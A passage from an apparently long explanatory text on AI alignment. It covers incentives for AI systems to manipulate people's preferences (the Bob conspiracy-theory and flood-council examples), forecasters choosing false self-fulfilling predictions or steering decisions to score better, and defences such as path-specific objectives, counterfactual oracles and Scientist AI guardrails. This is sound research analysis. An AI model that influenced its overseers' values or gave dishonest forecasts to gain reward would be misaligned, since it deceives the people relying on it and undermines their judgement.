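A diagram shows where an incentive could arise but not what the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, would do over time. To study this, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of repeated choice called a Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system observes the state of the world and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines how probable each possible next state is. The best policy earns the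 highest expected total reward. The rule for awarding rewards never changes.

In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, it can. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′;
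- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The same step can now have several scores, because a person may welcome it in one cognitive state and hate it in another. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The flood council's case is normatively ambiguous because its preferred plan changes between weights of 0.7 and 0.8.

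The cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A change in θ can therefore be a belief change, a weight change or a lasting value change, which must be kept separate to distinguish prediction from evaluation. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to say that someone who has merely learned a fact has a new reward function, but they group these changes together because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

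To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy as the baseline, under which the system always does nothing. The person's cognitive state may still change under this policy, and the natural reward evolution is the probability of each sequence of states that could result. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. As before, an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences the person.

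This definition covers more cases than the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the most accurate report has to include a map, and the map happens to change the council's weights. If the system is rewarded for accuracy, every best policy changes the weights, so Carroll and colleagues would call this an influence incentive. Everitt and colleagues would call it a side effect, because changing the weights doesn't raise the score. If an equally accurate report without the map left the weights alone, there would be no incentive under either definition.

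It is unclear what inaction means for a forecaster. If it means giving the council no report, every informative report counts as influence, since it changes what the council believes. If it means using the usual layout, any slant in that layout becomes part of the baseline and doesn't count as influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline can be hard to define, and advise particular caution when it is. For the split, the most useful comparison is probably between reports that give people the same beliefs, because it isolates the changes a forecaster shouldn't make.

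### How a long series of ratings can reward influence

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state.

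Suppose the system's objective is to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob is still in his natural state when he first sees the theories, so the first influencing step lowers the total by 100 points. Each later influencing step adds 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it influences him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
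| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The best policy over one or two steps is to leave him alone, but over three or more it is to show him conspiracy theories every time, even though his natural self would never have wanted this.

The same thing can happen through framing alone. Suppose a forecaster writes the council a monthly report, and can either set out the figures plainly or arrange the same figures around photographs of threatened houses. The councillors think the first report with photographs is manipulative and rate it −100, whereas they would have rated a plain one 10. But the photographs make them care much more about homes, and they rate every later report with photographs +100. If the makers train the forecaster to maximise its total rating over three or more reports, its best policy is to use the photographs every month.

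The change in the councillors doesn't have to last for the system to have an incentive to cause it. Bob recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone for a step, and one plain report might return the council to its old weights. The incentive exists because the next set of photographs arrives before the council can recover. A study that measured only whether people's values stayed changed after the reports stopped would not detect it.

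One objection is that Bob's −100 must be too small, because if he truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would give a score low enough to outweigh all the pleasure his future self might get from it. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, giving each version of Bob a reason to exaggerate more than the other.

More fundamentally, the total combines scores from different cognitive states as if they were on one scale. In another example, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 before being influenced, and inaction 25 and influence 20 afterwards. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. But over two or more steps, the policy with the highest total is to influence the person, because the influenced version scores everything higher. A forecaster rewarded through ratings could likewise gain by making councillors rate everything more generously,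 even if they would prefer a plain report both before and after the change.

Influence may not always be bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but her scores are the same as his, so no rule that uses only the scores and probabilities can recommend both. The makers have to judge which changes are acceptable, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

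### Why shorter planning doesn't remove every incentive

Bob's case goes wrong only after the second step, so a shorter planning horizon might prevent the problem. The planning horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count when the system chooses a policy. Researchers had disagreed about whether shortening it would help, and Carroll and colleagues explained the disagreement by separating three effects.

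- **A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible.** If it takes ten reports to change a council's weights, a forecaster trained on one report at a time can't learn to carry out the whole plan.
- **A longer horizon gives influence more time to pay off.** This is what happens with Bob, where the early loss is worth taking only if enough steps follow.
- **A longer horizon can reveal delayed costs.** Influence that pays today may lower later scores, and a short-sighted system ignores those.

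They proved a general result about the second effect for cases with finitely many states and actions, where each action's result is certain, the person has two possible cognitive states, and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it can without it, then every best policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. Even a tiny advantage is enough, because it recurs at every step after the change, while the reward given up to make the change is finite.

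Clickbait illustrates the third effect. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user trust the site less, which lowers later rewards. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait for a user who still trusts it. A system with a longer horizon chooses ordinary news until the final step, when losing trust can no longer lower later rewards. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. For a forecaster, the equivalent is an alarming summary that gets a top rating on the day but loses the forecaster the council's trust by the following year.

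The three effects can combine so that influence is worthwhile only over a middle range of horizons. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible within one step, not worthwhile over two to five, the best policy over six to fifteen, and not worthwhile over sixteen or more. Lengthening the horizon can also remove one kind of influence while making another worthwhile. For example, a recommender might stop using clickbait and learn to encourage addiction instead.

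It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a forecaster chooses each report separately, but picks the one with the highest predicted chance that the council will renew its contract next year. Each choice looks short-sighted, but the chance of renewal depends on many later reports. If the makers keep retraining the forecaster on the results, it can approach the policy that a far-sighted system would choose. Carroll and colleagues proved this for recommenders under simplifying assumptions, including that predictions of long-term results become accurate enough.

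Another design leaves thinking ahead to the overseer, who rates each action partly on its expected later effects. The system is trained only on that rating and the immediate reward. *MONA* (2025) includes a proof, using the test of Everitt and colleagues, that a system trained this way has no control incentive over later states. It does have one over the present state and the overseer's approval. A forecaster trained this way couldn't gain by preparing the council to give higher ratings next year, but it could still gain by swaying councillors before they rate its current report.

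### Whose judgement should count

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, the makers could change whose scores the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities. The table gives the best policy for Bob under each, assuming a series of at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Influence him | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
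| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence him | Ignores whatever the person thought earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still reward influence |
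| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must leave the natural development unchanged | Leave him alone | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone if he is in his natural state, otherwise keep influencing him | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to choose it |
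| ParetoUD | That of every cognitive state the person could reach | Leave him alone | May permit only inaction |

Some existing systems roughly fit these categories. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommenders on engagement to real-time reward. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. Under final reward, a single step is enough to make influencing Bob the best policy. A forecaster trained on councillors' ratings would have the same problem.

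Initial reward, which counts only the person's starting preferences, can let the system gain by preventing change, even though it seems to remove any gain from changing those preferences later. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-reward policy is to keep him one, and to turn him back if he recovers. Periodically asking him again what he wants may not help, because by then he will ask to stay as he is.

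The flood council could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.7, and the makers reward the forecaster according to how the chosen plan scores at that weight. Then the councillors meet families who lost someone in the last flood, and raise the weight to 0.8 for reasons they would stand by. Left alone, they will choose plan A, which scores 1.0 at the old weight. A report that brings them back to 0.7 would make them choose plan B, which scores 2.2. The forecaster gains 1.2 points by undoing a change the councillors made for themselves.

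Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial self's score will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he is. A system that maximises natural shifts reward will do the same, because Derek would have kept longing to be a poet if left alone.

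ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, starts from a requirement called unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if every cognitive state θ that the person could reach rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for any cognitive state without making it worse for another. This allows influence, but only when every version of the person would accept it. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst result. An AI system may therefore encourage either career.

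How much this allows depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the council could reach only the weights 0.7 and 0.8, and without a forecaster it would build nothing, which scores zero. Both flood plans score above zero at both weights, so a report leading to either plan passes. But if the council would have chosen plan B anyway, a report that leads it to plan A fails, because at 0.7 plan A scores 1.0 and plan B scores 2.2. The more the possible versions of the council disagree, the fewer policies pass, until inaction may be the only one left. Inaction is reasonable for Bob, but for a forecaster it could mean withholding a useful report because some possible version of the council would dislike the result.

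### Rewarding a system as if the valuer had not changed

Another approach keeps the original reward except for the part that a system earns by changing the person. Everitt and colleagues suggested doing this for the recommender by training a separate model to predict which posts the original user would click on, and rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The recommender would then earn nothing by changing the user's opinions, but would still be rewarded for showing posts that suit the user. The predictions have to be about the original user, because a model that had learned how earlier posts change people would put that influence back into the reward.

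Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this idea. They call part of a situation "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action on it could easily cause harm. People's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that reaches the system by routes that avoid the delicate part.

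To calculate it, the makers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would have developed after that action. They can make this estimate by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how people normally change, or holding the delicate part at its present value. They then work out what reward the real action would have earned if the delicate part had developed as estimated. The system's action must not affect the estimate, because it would then still influence the reward through the delicate part.

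For the flood council, the delicate part is the weight on deaths. Suppose the makers hold it at 0.7 when they calculate the council's satisfaction. The report that opens with lives may still move the council's actual weight to 0.8 and lead it to score plan A at 4.0. But in the calculation the weight stays at 0.7, so the council chooses plan B and scores it at 2.2. The report that opens with the map also gets 2.2, so the forecaster no longer gains by choosing the layout that changes the council.

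The makers would have to decide how to treat the council's beliefs. If they hold the whole cognitive state fixed, the forecaster gets no reward for correcting a mistake about the number of deaths. If they let beliefs vary and reward the council's immediate rating, the forecaster can gain by misleading the council. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible solution, scoring each step as the person would with correct beliefs. This fits the split between beliefs and weights well, but the makers would have to separate the two and know which beliefs are correct.

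A system with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes in the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and an ordinary agent would push them into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Likewise, a forecaster could adapt to a council that had changed its mind after an election, without gaining anything from changing the council's mind.

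### Effects that remain without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change people doesn't prevent the change. In the flood example, both reports now earn 2.2, so the forecaster has no reason to avoid the one that moves the council to 0.8. If the makers add a tiny bonus for brevity and that report is one line shorter, it becomes the best choice, and the council's weight changes as much as before.

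Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked became more likely to return. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate but let the system still earn rewards by building loyalty. Over 100 runs, three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulation strengthened their existing tastes. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift.

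The amount of drift depends on the rule the researchers assumed for the users, but the result shows that the method is safe only under a further condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate part is stable if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. A single counterexample can show that something isn't stable, but proving stability seems hard.

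Whether a council's weights are stable is therefore an empirical question. If the order of a report rarely matters, removing the incentive may be nearly enough. In practice, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific reward when there is more than one step, so the makers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to measure something like the council's weights and decide which parts of people's minds to treat as delicate.

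*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably influence how people form their preferences. It calls for designers to govern how those preferences develop, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and have limited exposure to manipulation. This approach addresses side effects that a designer who measures only incentives would miss. But it can conflict with the prediction-evaluation split. If the makers reward a forecaster for moving the council's weights in an approved direction, changing those weights again becomes a way for it to earn reward. The makers could avoid this by having someone else test the reports for their effects on readers and reject the worst layouts, provided the makers don't then train the forecaster to pass the test.

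## Forecasters trained to have no stake in the outcome

A forecaster has no incentive to influence the world through its answers if its makers never select it for the effects those answers have. The makers of tide tables, for example, fit a calculation to past tides and keep it the next year whether this year's readers put to sea or stayed in harbour.

This is the strongest case for the prediction-evaluation split. A capable AI system built the same way might be able to predict which report would change a council's weights, but nothing in its training would have favoured writing that report. People could also ask it how its forecasts were likely to affect them, and it would have no incentive to answer falsely.

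### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a tide table has no effect on the tides. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes these performative predictions as common, occurring whenever a model makes predictions about people. Some become true because people react to them, and others become false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives credit scoring as an example of the second kind, since customers may change their finances to suit the model until it no longer works.

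Suppose the flood council wants to know how many residents will approve of plan A, and many residents base their opinions on what other residents think. If the council publishes a forecast of 10% approval, 10% will approve, and if it publishes 90%, 90% will. Either forecast would be exactly accurate, so accuracy gives the council no reason to prefer one, and no later survey could show that it had published the wrong one.

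Let f(p) be the share of residents who approve after reading a forecast of p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Here 10% and 90% are both fixed points.

A forecast of approval predicts how residents will judge the plan, unlike a forecast of deaths, which predicts an outcome for the council to judge. Residents who read a forecast of 90% approval may infer that the plan is better than they thought, which is a belief change. They may start to object less to the demolitions because their neighbours seem not to mind, which is a weight change. Or they may keep their old opinion but give a different answer in the survey. The approval figure would be the same in all three cases.

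### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

Forecasters are often rewarded with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true probabilities earns the highest average score. One example is the quadratic rule. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who reports a probability of p receives

2r − p² − (1 − p)²

where r is the probability it gave to whatever happened. An honest forecaster averages p² + (1 − p)². If the makers score the approval forecast on residents picked at random, 10% and 90% both average 0.82, while an accurate forecast of 50% would average only 0.5. The rule rewards certainty, which is harmless when the forecaster can't affect how certain the outcome is.

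When it can, honesty may stop paying. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

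which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the quadratic rule to this curve gives the following scores.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This is false, although the forecast makes a run almost certain. An honest forecast of a 10% chance would have scored lower but left the bank fairly safe.

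Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for events with three or more outcomes.

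A different kind of training avoids the problem. The makers repeatedly publish a forecast, see what probability results, and adjust the forecast towards that probability, treating it as fixed. This never rewards the forecaster for moving the outcome, and under suitable conditions the forecaster settles on an honest fixed point, a forecast that matches the probability that results from publishing it.

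The fixed point it settles on depends on its first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% makes the chance of a run 47.6%, and repeated adjustment lowers the forecast to 10%. A first forecast of 70% makes the chance 71.8%, and repeated adjustment raises the forecast to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a system safer because it is honest and doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. Still, the chance of a run depends on an arbitrary first forecast that nobody chose for its consequences.

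### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke gets rid of the feedback altogether. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time people read the answer, and the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

I × S(F, o)

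where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting the average value that F would have if nobody read the answer. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because the oracle is paid only when there is nobody to manipulate.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world slightly different from the one its readers live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. A forecast of 10.5 would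 have been self-fulfilling for that company, but the design does not reward the network for finding it.

The hidden-answer figure may be more useful for the split. If 40% of residents would approve of plan A without reading any forecast, the oracle reports 40%. Publishing that figure may make it wrong, but the council still learns what residents thought before a forecast influenced them.

The design limits which questions people can ask. Someone must be able to check the answer when it stays hidden, so an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes test the treatment without having seen the prediction. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant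 that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested in 2025 that Scientist AI make its predictions for an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

None of these designs specifies how to word the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing might choose words that make its prediction come true. Hiding the scored answers removes the reward for doing so. But the council still reads some answers, and the score gives the oracle no reason to word them in a way that leaves the council's weights unchanged.

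### Forecasts for each available action

Under the split, forecasters usually give a separate forecast for each action, which removes much of the feedback. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which governments impose social distancing if forecasters think a large outbreak is more likely than not, and distancing prevents the outbreak. No single probability of an outbreak can then be correct, but forecasters can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them.

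Once the council has built the defence in plan A, the report has little effect on flood damage. It can still affect approval of the plan, because residents can react to the forecast even after the plan is settled, so specifying the action doesn't remove the feedback. The method works best for forecasts of physical consequences and worst for forecasts of what people will think.

It also lets the forecaster gain by steering the council towards the more predictable plan, because the makers can check only the forecast for the plan that the council carries out. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. In a flood version of the example, plan A has a 50% chance of keeping a street dry and plan B has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both chances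 honestly, the council picks plan A and the forecaster averages −0.69. If it reports only 20% for plan A, the council picks plan B, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster then averages a better score, −0.56, because plan B's result is easier to predict.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. Steering the council towards a predictable plan now raises all the scores equally, so no forecaster gains an advantage. Hudson proved that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, this kind of training also produced more accurate forecasts across all the actions and better results for the decision-maker.

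Hudson's proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities and that the decision-maker's preferences are fixed. If the council's weights can change, "the action the council most prefers" no longer picks out a single plan. The same cancellation might also remove the gain from changing those weights, but Hudson did not prove this.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI is meant to remove the stake earlier, in the training data. Language models learn from text by people who argue, flatter and pursue goals, so a model that imitates the text may learn to do the same. In their 2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues would therefore label each record before training. They would enter direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts, and for almost everything else they would record only that somebody had claimed it.

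For example, the system's training data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", rather than giving the sentence without a source. The truth of the claim is a separate, unobserved variable, and the system has to estimate its probability from all the other evidence. A user can then ask whether a claim is true and get a different answer from the one most people would give.

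The method treats value judgements the same way, recording "Red is the best colour" as something a particular person said. Bengio and colleagues use this to answer the objection that their method must take a side on whether moral claims can be true. Everyone can agree that somebody said torture is wrong, whether or not they think the claim itself can be true. The researchers add that if moral claims are true or false, the system is not guaranteed to find out which.

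The forecaster can learn that some residents would give up 40 homes to prevent a death and others only 20, without adopting either rate. But its answers can still affect its readers' value judgements, even if its own beliefs contain none.

### Training without feedback from consequences

The forecaster is trained to report the honest posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from fixed data and a broad prior (the starting assumptions). The training penalty, or loss, is zero only when the forecaster's answers match the honest posterior exactly.

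In consequence-invariant training, the makers of a system may not use the effects of its published answers as feedback, either to train it or to choose between its saved versions. If they tried five versions on real councils and kept the one whose forecasts did best, they would break this rule, even if they had never rewarded influence directly. They may record what happened and include it in the data for a later training run, but only as something for the next forecaster to explain.

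One objection is that a system good enough at prediction might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training gives the system nothing to gain from this. Hudson lists several ways that steering the outcome might arise even if nobody trains for it directly. A forecaster might learn to search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score. One trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect the outcome. Economic competition might also select for steering. If councils renew their contracts with whichever forecaster they find most agreeable, and the others go out of business, the market selects forecasters for the effects of their answers.

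Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future forecasters. Taken literally, this rule restricts the company's decisions as well as its training code. A business that drops unpopular products would find the rule hard to follow.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If the prior treats futures that share the same past as equally likely, then the training process must treat a forecaster the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. For example, suppose a number moves left or right at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A forecaster that respects the symmetry between left and right can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it to −5 as well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image.

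The protection is therefore strongest where such symmetries exist. A council that comes to care more about deaths is not obviously the mirror image of one that comes to care more about homes, so the symmetry may do little to rule out a tilt in one direction. This is an inference from the definition, and it does not affect the simpler ban on feedback.

### Treating publication as an event

A forecaster without feedback still has to deal with forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Bengio and colleagues treat the publication of an answer as an intervention, meaning an outside change whose effects the forecaster can predict. The system can answer the question "what share of residents would approve if we published 10%?" and then ask the same about every other figure. A published figure q is consistent if

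q = the forecaster's probability, given that q is published

In the approval example, 10% and 90% both pass. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, chooses between them instead of the forecaster, using explicit criteria that people have audited. If several figures pass, it might pick the one with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If none passes, it can pick the figure that comes closest to passing or publish nothing.

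Making the choice openly is an improvement on the bank example, where the starting point of training decided it, because people can read the program's rule and change it. But the rule may still decide what residents come to think. Suppose the specified harm is death by flooding, and high approval makes the council more likely to build plan A, which prevents more deaths. Under the rule, the program would then publish a forecast of 90% approval, and 90% of residents would approve. Their approval would no longer be an independent check on the plan, because the safety rule would have produced it. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss a case like this, but it follows from one of the criteria they allow.

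Publishing no forecast would avoid influencing approval. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system should withhold predictions that would influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, such as by swaying an election. The council could apply the same policy to approval forecasts and still ask about deaths and homes.

### The safety bound

Training only approximates the honest posterior, so it might produce a forecaster whose errors happen to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues' central theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

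People first specify a harmful event, H. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the forecaster to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with saying nothing, and blocks the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.) A forecaster counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe. This test uses probabilities from the honest posterior, so it may miss hazards that the data don't reveal.

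Now sort all possible forecasters into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training loss. The theorem is:

probability that training yields a dangerous forecaster ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous forecasters in any band before training, when the system's settings are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

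Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by no more than C_bad, so the average over all bands can't exceed R_shell times C_bad. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody can yet calculate either term directly. The inequality itself requires only that a suitable C_bad exists and that training can't produce forecasters that were impossible at the start. Whether it offers much reassurance depends on further assumptions:

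- Dangerous forecasters are very rare in every band.
- Training contains no signal from consequences, so it has no direct reason to favour the dangerous ones.
- Nobody has rigged the data or the prior.
- The honest posterior would itself be safe to use behind the guardrail.

Forecasters that cause serious harm should be rare, the argument goes, because such harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the system as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users over 100 important turns each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of forecasters made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

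Mistakes in a real neural network may well have a common cause. A single flaw could make it underrate every slow psychological harm, and then 10,000 errors would be almost as likely as one. In their technical appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors line up with common directions of variation among forecasters. They suggest testing the claim by searching for dangerous forecasters in narrow bands, which could refute it if many turned up but could not prove it.

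Another objection is that a system might contain information its answers don't reveal. Proponents reply that the system must give its reasoning as explicit claims, each with a probability, and that training penalises inconsistent claims. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some internal knowledge may not be expressible in words.

### Whether the bound covers a change in weights

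Suppose training succeeds completely and the forecaster matches the honest posterior. It makes no errors, coordinated or otherwise, and gives the council the correct figures for both flood plans. But the report still opens with the lives saved and shifts the council's weight far enough to change its choice from plan B to plan A.

If H is something else, such as an AI system escaping human control, the theorem doesn't cover this change. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes, misuse, agents that other people build around a forecaster, and interactions among several forecasters. Influence through an honest answer would be another gap, though they don't name it.

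The designers could make the weight change the harmful event. H might be that "the forecasts cause most councils to change their weight on deaths by more than 0.05 for at least a year". The theorem would still hold, because it allows any event that people can state. Its reassurance would depend on how well the guardrail worked, because a forecaster counts as dangerous only for the harm that gets past the guardrail.

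An honest forecaster with no stake in the result would predict its own influence as readily as anything else, so the guardrail could block a report likely to have a large effect on people. This is an advantage over a forecaster trained on approval, which might gain by understating its influence. The protection depends on the designers having thought of the harm, on someone having measured how reports change people, and on it being safe to withhold the report. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risks need a separate analysis. A council with a flood season approaching is one such case.

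Small effects are harder to catch. Suppose the guardrail blocks any report that raises the log-odds of H by 0.1, and each of 1,000 reports raises them by 0.01. Every report passes, but if the effects add up, the total rise is 10, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of about 22 to 1. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable releases could combine in this way, and say that designers must check or assume the safety of the whole series separately. If the total exceeds A_safe, the honest posterior counts as dangerous, even though all its answers are accurate. Most forecasters very close to it would probably be dangerous too, so R_shell could be near 1 and the bound would be uninformative. This inference from the definitions doesn't show a mistake in the theorem, because Bengio and colleagues limit its rarity argument to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones.

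### Who chooses the questions, words and explanations

Whoever writes the questions for Scientist AI's forecaster, or the program that generates them, chooses which consequences to ask about. That choice is itself a judgement of what matters, and it is now made outside the AI. If the council's staff ask for the probability that plan A prevents at least eight deaths and never ask about the tenants, even a perfectly honest forecaster will give them an answer only about deaths.

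Most of the wording also comes from outside the forecaster. In the formal model, publishing an answer means releasing a number, so two reports with the same numbers in a different order are the same release, and the guardrail as defined can't distinguish between them. The designers could add a description of the layout to the context and ask the forecaster to predict each version's effects. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every selection the surrounding program makes, which would naturally cover layouts. Their examples of acceptable criteria include calibration and predicted harm, but not a layout's effect on readers' weights.

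Explanations give the system more room to influence people than a single number does. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the forecaster estimates how likely each is to be true. The system can show these statements to the user along with its answer, which makes the reasoning easier to check. The Explainer is not rewarded for persuading anyone.

However, the statements that best help predict an outcome may not give a balanced view of the choice. To predict deaths under plan B, the Explainer might propose that many elderly people live alone on the lowest street and that the water would reach them at night. Both statements could be true and relevant, and both could make a reader care more about deaths. Predicting the number of demolished homes, by contrast, might require only a map and a count. The system may also sample several sets of statements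 for the same question, so someone must choose which set to show. A rule that always showed the statements with the greatest effect on the probability would be explicit and easy to audit, but it could still put the elderly residents at the top of every report.

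## Framing experiments with the same outcomes in different words

Even a forecaster with no stake in the outcome has to put its numbers into words, and psychologists have studied how such wording affects readers since the early 1980s. They first showed that wording could reverse people's choices, and later tried to find out whether it did so by changing what people believed or how much weight they gave to different considerations.

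### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the people each programme would save, and the other read about the people who would die.

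| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
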